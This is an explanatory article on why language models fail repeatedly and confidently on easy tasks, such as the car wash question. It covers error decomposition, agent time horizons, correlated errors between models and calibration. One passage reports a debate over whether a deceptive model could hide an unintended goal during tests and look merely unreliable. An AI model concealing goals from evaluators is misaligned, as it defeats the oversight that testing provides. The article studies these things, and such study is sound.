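# Predicting where AI systems are confidently wrong

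## What a blind spot in an AI system is

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn from very large collections of text, and can write working software and solve difficult mathematical problems. They also get some easy questions wrong, in some cases every time. A blind spot is a kind of task that such a system repeatedly fails without signalling doubt, although it does well on tasks that look similar or harder. One example, the car wash question, spread around the world in February 2026.

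### The car wash question

A person who wants to wash their car asks a chatbot whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash, but most chatbots recommended walking because the distance is short. 柯 (2026), in *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？*, an article published on 13 February on the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, traced the question's popularity to a ChatGPT conversation posted on X. ChatGPT had advised walking partly because the drive might get the car dirty. Two days later, a Mastodon user posted that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral had all recommended walking, and later papers give the Mastodon post as the origin.

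A screenshot of one answer doesn't show whether the model would answer the same way again. Opper, a company that gives customers access to many models through one service, published what appears to be the first systematic test on 19 February. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked 53 models the question with no other instructions and required each to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a written reason. On the first attempt, 42 chose walk. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five chose drive every time, 15 sometimes, and 33 never. Some of the first answers had therefore been luck. For example, Perplexity's Sonar first chose drive, for the strange reason that walking burns calories and producing food pollutes, then chose walk all ten times with the same argument. Opper has an interest in the result because the article recommends adding context to prompts and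 Opper sells tools for doing that, but it published the data from every run.

According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, AI sceptics took the failures as confirmation that the technology is less intelligent than people suppose. But when a survey firm put the same forced choice to 10,000 people for Wunderlich, only 71.5% correctly chose drive. Some of the others were presumably careless, and nobody reports whether they would repeat the mistake, whereas 33 of the models made it ten times out of ten.

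The answer also depends on the text that comes before the question. Developers usually put standing instructions, known as a system prompt, before the user's message. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six prompt conditions, with the distance at 100 metres. The model never recommended driving when it had no system prompt or when it was given the role of an expert adviser. It answered correctly 17 times out of 20 when instructed to write down the situation, task, action and result in that order, but only 6 times when given a user profile that mentioned the car was in the driveway.

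In all 17 of those correct runs, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it wrote about getting the person there. So the failures did not come from a missing fact about car washes. When Jo followed up on a wrong answer by asking how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 95% of the runs without a system prompt, though that question largely reveals the answer.

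A follow-up two weeks later found that the fix can fail inside a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tried the same ten-line instructions on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got 100 correct answers out of 100. With the same four steps in the system prompt of a real product, an interview coach whose instructions had grown to more than 60 lines, correct answers fell to 0 of 20 for one user profile and 6 of 20 for another. Jo attributes the drop to directives such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to state a conclusion before it has reasoned. One output, for example, began by recommending a walk and ended by telling the user to drive.

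That explanation rests on few outputs, and the long prompt differs from the short one in many other ways. Even so, the counts alone show that a blind spot belongs to a model together with its instructions. A developer who tests the model under a short prompt can therefore miss a failure that every customer will encounter.

### How language models work and how developers train them

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually split into several. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

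Training usually begins with next-token pretraining. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters (its internal numbers) so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. Nobody has to label the examples, since the right answers are already in the text.

Preference training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. People or other models compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use these judgments to adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones.

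Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can verify, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. Attempts that pass the check earn a reward, and training makes the steps in those attempts more likely.

Researchers compare the resulting models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The headline score is normally an average, so a model can score 95% and still fail every task of a particular kind.

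Token probabilities measure the car wash failure more finely than counting answers does. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much more probable each of seven models with public parameters made "walk" than "drive". They varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they did the same with trips to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near and driving if it is far. A model that applied the requirement that the car be at the car wash would favour driving there at every distance.

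No model did that. In all seven, the preference for walking fell with distance along the same S-shaped curve for the car wash as for the coffee shop, and the purpose of the trip only shifted the whole curve some way towards driving. In six models this shift was too small at short distances, and they began to prefer "drive" to "walk" only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. At 10 kilometres these models give the right answer for the car wash, but they would give much the same answer for the coffee shop.

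The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving throughout, because its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee shop ten metres away. Wunderlich had got "drive" from the same model in only one run out of ten. The two tests used different distances, and Wunderlich had the model write out a reason, while Li and colleagues read the probabilities without letting it reason first. Either difference might explain the gap, so a claim that a model passes or fails the car wash question should include how the question was asked.

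### Three conditions

A failure is a blind spot if it repeats on the same kind of task, the system does not signal it, and it cannot be predicted from the system's performance on similar or harder tasks. Each condition takes away one of the user's easy defences, which are asking again, watching for hedges, and taking extra care where the system has a poor record.

An error is not a blind spot if anyone who runs the question again will catch it. For example, a model might add a column of figures wrongly once and then get it right the next nine times. The boundary is a matter of degree. GPT-5 chose "drive" in seven of Wunderlich's ten runs, and its three failures look more like unreliability than a blind spot.

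A hard problem that everyone fails can meet the first two conditions but not the third. A chatbot may produce a confident false proof of a famous open conjecture every time someone asks for one, but the problem's difficulty warns the user, and a sensible user would check the proof line by line. The third condition depends on how hard a user would judge the problem to be, which universal failure alone doesn't show. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) gave eight models 100 brainteasers meant to be trivial for people and found three that no model answered correctly in any run. Tang calls these shared blind spots, which seems right under the third condition if people do find them easy, though the study has no formal human baseline. The number of runs is also unclear. The paper reports ten per question but also 300 responses per model, which would mean three per question.

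A model that declines to answer may be failing at something it could have done, and it may decline every time. But the user knows there is no answer to rely on, so the second condition does not hold.

Many responses fall between a refusal and a silent error, because the model mentions a problem with the question but helps anyway. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 1,145 questions that each hide an impossibility, such as a plan for carrying water with a slotted spoon, among figures that invite calculation. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, pointed out the impossibility and refused to go along with it in 54.8% of cases. It did the whole calculation without comment in 31.1%, and mentioned the problem but helped anyway in 13.5%. GLM-5.1 pointed out the impossibility and refused half as often, in 27.1% of cases, but it also made slightly fewer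 silent errors (28.6%), because most of its failures included some remark about the problem.

On an ordinary scoreboard Claude Opus 4.7 is far ahead. If the concern is errors that arrive without any signal, the two are about level. (These percentages say little about everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept the questions that had made a strong model fail.)

The car wash question meets the first condition for the 33 models that never chose driving. The error also extends beyond the one sentence that spread online. When Li and colleagues asked ten models, in versions available in July 2026, whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

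The evidence for the second condition is good but not perfect. The written reasons that Wunderlich collected were mostly brisk arguments about distance and fuel. A few mentioned the car. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, wrote that driving might make sense for an automatic wash, but then chose "walk". The probabilities are more informative, and they show very little doubt. In Li and colleagues' test, each of the six models that failed had an average preference for "walk" equivalent to odds of between about nine to one and nearly a million to one.

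The third condition is the least precise, because someone has to decide which tasks count as similar. In a wider test of 14 models, Li and colleagues sorted questions by the kind of unstated requirement they contain. Models averaged between 82% and 93% on questions where the chosen means could not do the job, a service did not offer what the user needed, a precondition was missing, or a step in a procedure was missing. They averaged 61.5% on questions where an object had to be present at the destination. A tester who had tried only the first four kinds would have had no reason to expect the drop. A tester who used finer categories could still miss failures. In at least one of Tang's 20 categories, self-defeating actions, there were some questions that every model got wrong in every run and others that no model ever got wrong.

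Once someone has described the kind of task that fails, the failure on the tyre question is no longer surprising. It therefore seems most useful to apply the third condition as someone who has not yet seen the failure would. A listed blind spot is still a blind spot of the system, even if its users now know to look out for it.

A right answer also doesn't show that the gap is absent. Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. For example, walking to the car wash is fine if the errand is to buy a gift card, because the car doesn't need to be there. Claude Opus 4.6 got nearly every question right when the requirement applied, but acted as if it applied in 18% of trials where it did not. GPT-5.4 made this error in 31% of trials, and human raters in about 10%. A benchmark that contains only the unedited version of each question rewards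 a model for always choosing the cautious option, so it would show one blind spot closing without measuring the opposite error.

### The blind spot of the eye

The term "blind spot" comes from the anatomy of the eye. Nerve fibres run across the inner surface of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and leave the eye at one point as the optic nerve. That point has no light-sensitive cells, so light that falls on it produces no signal. People don't see a hole there because the brain fills the gap with the colour and pattern of the surroundings and, when both eyes are open, each eye sees the part that the other misses.

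The French physicist Edme Mariotte described the eye's blind spot in the 1660s. Anyone can find it by closing the left eye, fixing the right eye on a mark on a table, and sliding a coin slowly to the right. The coin vanishes at roughly 15 degrees from the mark, and the table top seems to continue across the place where it lies. Staring harder does not reveal the gap, because the filled-in patch looks like its surroundings. The gap shows up only when a test places a known object in it.

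Much of this also applies to language models. A fluent reason for walking to the car wash looks like any other fluent reason, and it took someone who already knew the answer to notice that anything was missing. But the eye's blind spot is in nearly the same place in every healthy person, for anatomical reasons, and nobody has a comparable map for a language model. It is also uncertain whether a second model would cover the first one's blind spots, as a second eye does, because eight models from two companies all missed the same three of Tang's brainteasers.

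Any suspected blind spot raises several questions. Is the failure structured, meaning that it concentrates on identifiable kinds of input and returns when they do? Does the system's confidence reveal it? That depends on calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Can anyone predict the failure beforehand, from how developers trained the model or from the model's jaggedness, the unevenness of its abilities across other tasks? If not, can testers find it before users do? Does it last once developers know about it?

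## Random mistakes and repeated mistakes

Two hypothetical models each get 80% of a set of two-answer questions right. The erratic model has an independent 20% chance of error each time it answers any question. The consistent model always gets the same 20% of the questions wrong and the rest right. Both models will score about the same on a benchmark that includes each question only once.

Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer distinguishes the two models. The erratic model's majority answer is right when three, four or five of its attempts are right. These outcomes have probabilities of 0.2048, 0.4096 and 0.3277, so the model's accuracy rises to 94.2%. The consistent model stays at 80% because it gives the same answer all five times.

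Voting only helps on questions that a model gets right more than half the time. GPT-5 chose "drive" in seven of Wunderlich's ten car wash runs, so a majority vote over five runs would raise its accuracy from 70% to about 84%. A model that is right 40% of the time would drop to 32%, and the 33 models that never chose "drive" would stay at zero.

The erratic model shows random unreliability, meaning that its failures vary from one attempt to the next and follow no pattern across tasks. The consistent model's failures repeat, but they are structured only if the failed questions share a feature that someone can describe. Without such a feature, knowing which questions the model failed doesn't help predict whether it will fail a new one. Repeated runs of the same questions can't show whether the feature exists.

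### Bias and variance

Statisticians have a standard way to split error into a repeated part and a random part. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and the chance of error on a particular question is e, the average score over many attempts is 1 − e. Bias is the distance between this average and a perfect score of 1, so it equals e, and squared bias is e².

Variance is the average squared distance between single scores and their average. A right answer lies e above the average and occurs with chance 1 − e, while a wrong answer lies 1 − e below it and occurs with chance e. The variance is therefore (1 − e)e² + e(1 − e)², which simplifies to e(1 − e). Adding the two parts gives back the error rate:

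error = bias² + variance, or e = e² + e(1 − e)

For the erratic model, e is 0.2 on every question, so squared bias is 0.04 and variance is 0.16. For the consistent model, variance is 0 on every question, and squared bias is 1 on the fifth of questions it fails and 0 on the rest, which averages to 0.2. Error incoherence is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error.

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence | Accuracy with a vote of five |
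|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic model | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 94.2% |
| Consistent model | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 80% |

On a single two-answer question, error incoherence is e(1 − e) divided by e, or 1 minus the chance of error e. This makes it awkward for comparing models. If an erratic model's chance of error falls from 40% to 20% on every question, its error incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.8, although its mistakes are as patternless as before.

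On a set of two-answer questions, the highest possible error incoherence equals the model's accuracy, and a model reaches it only if its errors fall evenly on all questions. So it makes sense to compare models of similar accuracy, or to compare each model with its own maximum. A value of 0.5 is close to the maximum for a model with 60% accuracy, but for a model with 95% accuracy it means that much of the error comes from questions the model usually gets wrong.

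When a question has more than two options, a model can be wrong every time without always giving the same wrong answer. If it always picks at random among three wrong options, the squared-error version of the measure gives an error incoherence of one third, but asking again will never produce a right answer. A user who asks twice and sees the answer change does at least get a warning.

### The experiments in *The Hot Mess of AI*

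Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied this decomposition to language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do something unintended will consistently pursue a wrong goal or behave in ways that serve no goal. The research came out of a summer 2025 fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops Claude. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. All of these models write out reasoning before they answer.

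The tasks came from four sources. GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and MMLU covers general knowledge in the same format. In SWE-bench, a model has to fix bugs in real software. The fourth source was a set of questions about the model's own attitudes, for example to being disconnected.

To study bias and variance, Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question from one trained model, rather than training a model many times and comparing the results, as textbooks usually describe. For GPQA and MMLU, they placed ten different sets of example questions before each question and drew three answers with each set. They also asked the commercial models for a probability for every option instead of a single choice, so that the answers could reflect uncertainty.

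Their main measure penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gives to the right option. Bias is then the gap between the model's average prediction and the right answer, and variance is the scatter of single predictions around that average. A squared-error version gave the same qualitative results. For each of 500 SWE-bench tasks, they recorded which unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) each of 30 attempts passed. The formula for two-answer questions applies exactly to these results, with each unit test treated as a question.

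The clearest result is that error incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer. Hägele and colleagues found this by sorting questions by average reasoning length and dividing them into equal groups. Incoherence also rose with the number of actions on SWE-bench. On one of the questions about being disconnected, which they picked as an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt.

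Error doesn't necessarily become more random as tasks get harder. Accuracy was lower on the questions with longer reasoning, and in the two-answer case more error on every question would by itself lower error incoherence. For it to rise, the errors on the harder questions must be less concentrated, which means that the few errors models made on easy questions were more often the same error each time. This is probably the paper's most useful finding for anyone looking for blind spots. Mistakes in the answer keys could also explain it, since Hägele and colleagues assumed there were none. A model that consistently gives the right answer to a question with a wrong key will be scored as making the same error every time.

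The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU questions at every level of difficulty. Their error incoherence fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest questions.

Part of the rise could reflect better accuracy. If a smaller model fails a hard two-answer question nine times in ten and a larger model fails it half the time, error incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.5. MMLU questions have four options, so the formula is only a guide. Better accuracy can't explain the fall on easy questions, because accuracy improved there too. As the models grew, the mistakes they still made on easy questions became more repetitive.

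Hägele and colleagues also built an artificial task in which they controlled the goal. They recorded 20,000 paths of an algorithm stepping downhill towards the single lowest point of a simple function of four numbers. They then trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to predict the algorithm's next step. Each trained model tried to reach the lowest point by itself from 4,096 starting points, taking 2,048 steps from each. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. They concluded that the models learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

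In this experiment, however, "variance" means the scatter between starting points. The models always chose the most probable token, so rerunning a failed attempt from the same starting point would produce the same mistakes. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether asking again helps.

In the last experiment, Hägele and colleagues did test whether asking again helps. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged the probabilities within groups of up to 32 answers. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change. For the erratic model at the start of this section, averaging five answers would cut the variance from 0.16 to 0.032 and leave squared bias at 0.04. A majority vote reduces the error further, because it turns an average of 0.8 into a definite right answer. Neither method is practical when an attempt can't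 be undone, such as when an agent deletes a file or sends a payment.

### Objections to the measure

Critics of the paper pointed out that error incoherence is a ratio and does not measure the size of the error. A model that is wrong once in a thousand attempts on every question scores 0.999, while a model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. Hägele and colleagues explain in a blog post on the paper that they chose a ratio to separate the type of error from its rate. The separation is incomplete, because in the two-answer case the ratio on a single question depends only on the error rate. Many readers also took "incoherence" to mean muddled reasoning in general. Hägele and colleagues now write "error incoherence" and say that they measure only how consistent errors are from one attempt to another.

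The critics also thought the paper's emphasis on size was selective, because in many of the comparisons error incoherence fell or stayed level as models got larger. A co-author replied that the balance depends on how much weight each experiment gets. The blog post now describes the relationship between model intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent, which fits the evidence better than the claim that larger models are often more incoherent.

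A more technical objection is that question difficulty might explain the whole effect of reasoning length, since harder questions call for longer reasoning. Hägele and colleagues tried to rule this out by splitting the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were almost as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. This controls for differences between questions, but perhaps not for differences between the possible arguments on a single question. A question might have only one plausible short argument and several plausible long ones that lead to different answers. Any model's longer attempts would then vary more in their answers, but the length of the reasoning would not be the cause. The objection matters for claims about how models work, but the correlation is useful either way to a user who only wants to know whether another attempt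 might give a different answer.

The most serious disagreement is over what the results imply about dangerous AI. Hägele and colleagues take them as some evidence that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Critics replied that a deceptive model could hide such a goal during tests and would look friendly but a little unreliable. One author answered that a deceptive model would repeatedly cause the same unwanted outcome, so its behaviour would count as bias.

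That is correct by definition, but the measurement can only detect outcomes that occur in the test, and a set of science questions gives a deceptive model little reason to act on its goal. The blog post also lists hidden objectives among the things the method can't measure with confidence. The same limit applies to blind spots. If no question in a benchmark requires an object to be present at a destination, the benchmark won't detect the car wash kind of bias, however many times anyone runs it.

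### Failure on long tasks

METR is a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, which are models that carry out many steps on their own. It estimates how long software and research tasks take skilled people, then gives the same tasks to agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

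In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposes a simple explanation for why AI agents succeed less often at longer tasks. He suggests that an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, this is called a constant hazard rate. It gives each agent a half-life, as with a radioactive atom. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

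The model also fixes the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success at length t is 0.5 to the power t/T. Setting this to 0.8 gives t/T = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32. By the same calculation, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

This is purely random unreliability, where the agent's chance of failing a task depends only on the task's length. The best model in METR's first study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

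Claude Opus 4.5 fits a constant hazard much less well. On its original set of tasks, METR put the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, a ratio of about 0.09. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes, and the model would have succeeded at about 94% of 27-minute tasks.

Varied difficulty could produce such a gap even if every task had a constant hazard, as Ord had noted in a footnote. If half the tasks of every length are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours, the agent's 50% horizon over the whole set is about 44 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 7 minutes, a ratio of 0.16. Failures on the hard tasks bring the overall success rate below 80% even at short task lengths, while successes on the easy tasks keep it near 50% over a wide range of longer ones.

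The way METR fits its curve also contributes. METR fits one S-shaped curve to all of a model's results, with task length on a logarithmic scale, and reads both horizons off it. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the ratio between them as 4 to the power −1/β, where β is the steepness of the curve. A low ratio therefore means a flat curve, and failures on long or short tasks can flatten it.

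Only a few tasks determine where that curve lies. *How to game the METR plot* reports that only 14 of the tasks behind METR's estimates for 2025 take between one and four hours. A METR researcher wrote in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that the true 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 could just as well be 3.5 hours as 6.5. METR also found a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming extreme. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). But neither problem is large enough to make the results consistent with a constant hazard. If the 80% horizon stayed at 27 minutes, a 50% horizon of 3.5 hours would give a ratio of 0.13, and a 20% cut would give 0.12.

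It is not entirely clear what an 80% horizon means. It could be the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which its success rate averages 80% over all tasks. These differ because the average includes unusually hard tasks. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) reanalysed the data with a separate difficulty for each task, and according to Zhao, the choice of definition changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

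The same gap appears in newer data, but it is smaller. METR has since enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR has measured human times for only five of those. Zhao fitted curves to the ten models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes on the new set. For nine of them, the curve's steepness implies an 80% horizon of at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. On the older set, the fitted curves for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 imply ratios of about 0.27 and 0.29, which are much closer to Ord's 0.32.

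Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the hazard rise or fall as a task goes on, and found a falling hazard for every model. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the constant hazard. A falling hazard would mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it gets through the early part of a task. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks gives the same curve, because the agents that last a long time without failing are mostly those working on easy tasks. Zhao proves that no such curve, however precisely measured, can show that the hazard falls within a task.

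Repeated runs can help distinguish random mistakes from repeated ones. If each task has its own constant hazard, succeeding twice at a 30-minute task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally difficult 60-minute task. This also holds on average across easy and hard tasks, provided that the mix of difficulty doesn't change with length. The task length at which four runs all succeed half the time should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. Merlet Echavarría, whose preprint Zhao cites, found that this length was only 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary horizon on the older set and 2.39 times shorter on the newer one. If agents either always or never solved a given task, the two lengths would be equal. The data lie between purely random failures and failures fixed by the task, and runs of the same task agree more than a constant hazard allows.

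Another count supports the same conclusion. When METR ran a model several times on the same task, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. Zhao takes these figures from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

Zhao offers two explanations for the agreement. Errors might compound, so that the hazard rises as a task goes on, or human working time might be a poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI agent. The second explanation would be better for prediction, because something other than length would then separate the tasks an agent fails from those it completes, and a tester might be able to identify it. The evidence is not yet firm, because Zhao's result on the newer set disappears when the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times. The preprint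 also has a single author, who reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and that he checked it himself.

Ord's original model seems to work best where experimenters build a task from many similar steps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports results for nine models on tasks of adjustable length. A constant chance of failure per step fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, performance dropped sharply, and strong models stayed almost perfect up to some length and then failed. These failures are structured, since someone who knows the length at which they begin can predict them.

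Most repeated failures in METR's data are probably not blind spots, since long programming tasks are obviously difficult. The interesting cases are short tasks that a model fails every time. A time horizon can't reveal them because it averages over all tasks of the same length.

### When two models make the same mistake

Asking a model again can't reveal a mistake it repeats, but asking a different model can, to the extent that the two fail on different questions. Suppose both are 80% accurate on two-answer questions. If their errors are independent, the second model will disagree with the first on 80% of the first one's errors, and both will be wrong on only 4% of questions. If both fail on the same 20% of questions, they will never disagree, so the second model will reveal no errors and its agreement will give false reassurance.

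Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two public leaderboards, HELM and one run by Hugging Face, and on a CV-rating task. For the leaderboards, they counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time.

Some pairs of models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which builds on the other's language model, did so on 97% of the questions they both missed. More surprisingly, a model from Google and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87% of theirs, although neither company has publicly described any connection. Both of those models were wrong on about 22% of all questions, so a handful of coincidences can't explain the match.

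Kim and colleagues also found that models agreed more when they shared characteristics or were more accurate. The features they examined explained 34% to 62% of the variation across the three datasets. Choosing a reviewer from another developer may therefore help, but choosing the most accurate model available could partly undo the benefit. Hägele and colleagues cite Goel and colleagues (2025) for the conclusion that this similarity makes models less effective at checking each other's work.

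*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looks for mistakes that many models share, using 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On 160 of the questions, all 37 models were wrong. Each of these questions had ten options, so if the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong ones, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. On one question all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of them did. The models are now old, and newer ones may well answer many of these questions correctly.

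Studies of this kind usually use one answer per model, which can't distinguish repeated errors from random ones. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) introduces a measure that uses five runs of each model on a hard subset of GPQA. It pairs every run of one model with every run of the other, which gives 25 pairs per question. The measure is the number of pairs in which both runs give the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one is wrong. For the two 80% models above, it would be 0.11 if their errors were independent and 1 if they always failed the same fifth of the questions.

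Two models can also agree because a question has one especially tempting wrong answer. The paper therefore compares each pair with a baseline that accounts for how often the other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question. This correction makes sense for finding out whether two models are related, but it doesn't help a user who wants a second opinion, because a tempting wrong answer that every model gives does just as much harm. On the car wash question, for example, a vote among Wunderlich's 53 models would have chosen the wrong answer, walking, by 42 to 11.

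Errors may coincide partly because developers train on much of the same public text, so a misconception or gap in it can affect many models at once. Some models also start from the same base model or learn from the outputs of others. Mistakes in answer keys may also account for part of the agreement between accurate models, since two models that both give the right answer will both be marked wrong. Repeating the runs can't rule this out, because a correct answer marked wrong is as stable as a real blind spot, so someone has to check the questions that every model fails.

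## Why wrong answers can come with high confidence

Asking a model again doesn't expose a mistake it makes every time, so a user needs some other warning. One possible warning is low confidence, where confidence means the probability of being right that the model states or that someone can read from its output probabilities. Confidence helps predict errors, but it can be high even on questions the model usually gets wrong.

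### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right, and the same should hold at every other level q:

P(answer is right | confidence = q) = q

A single answer is either right or wrong, so researchers can only check this on many answers. They sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers n in each bin b out of N in total:

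ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 48 of them right, which is 80%. It gives another 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 percentage points.

Confidence can have a low calibration error without being useful. A model that is right 30% of the time and gives 30% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell which answers to distrust. Moon (2026) produced something close to this by accident in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* when training the open model OLMo 3 7B to improve its stated confidence. Two of the three trained versions gave 29% confidence for about 99% of the answers.

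Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, usually with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

### Three sources of confidence

Output probabilities are the most direct source of a confidence score. On a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability of the chosen letter. For a written answer, *I-CALM* (2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets √0.36, or 0.6. This score partly reflects wording. If a model gives "Paris" and "It's Paris" similar probabilities, each will look uncertain even though the answer is the same.

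The second source is the percentage a model states when asked for one. The model generates this percentage as text, like the rest of the answer, and next-token prediction doesn't force it to match the output probabilities. Reasoning models tend to state high values in a narrow range. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes extra training meant to correct this.

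Agreement between repeated answers is the third source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Each answer looks confident by itself, but together they show that the model had no stable answer. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes such inconsistency as a typical sign of missing knowledge.

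Agreement across repeated answers is a poor sign of correctness on the car wash question, because most of the models Wunderlich tested gave the same wrong answer every time. Output probabilities are a poor sign there too, since most of the models Li and colleagues measured strongly favoured the wrong answer, "walk".

### Calibration within groups

A model can be well calibrated overall and still be overconfident in one domain. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, all at 90% confidence. Of these, 900 come from a domain where it is 95% accurate and 100 from a domain where it is 45% accurate. It gets 855 + 45 = 900 right, or 90%, so its overall calibration error is zero. But a user who works only in the second domain sees 90% confidence on answers that are wrong 55% of the time.

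Calibration within groups is a stronger requirement because confidence has to match accuracy in each domain separately. In this example, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 5 points in the first domain and 45 in the second, with a weighted average of 9 points.

Testers have to name the groups before they can require calibration within each one. A model's accuracy is 0% on the group of questions it gets wrong and 100% on the group it gets right, so calibration in every possible group would require 0% confidence on every wrong answer and 100% on every right one. A practical test needs a list of groups that a tester can recognise from the question alone. If nobody thinks to separate questions about errands that need an object at the destination from other everyday questions, the test will average the results for the two.

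Accuracy measured on a small group of answers is also uncertain. A measured accuracy of 45% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 100 answers and about 16 with ten.

In Moon's experiments, good calibration in one domain failed to carry over to another. Moon showed each model its own answer, asked whether it was right, and adjusted the resulting probability to match the model's record on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. A program then kept only the answers whose adjusted probability exceeded 75%. On PopQA, a second set that ranges from well-known to obscure subjects, the program kept 29% of the answers, and fewer than 75% of those were right. When Moon fitted the adjustment on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious.

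### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers unintentionally reward this kind of overconfidence. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

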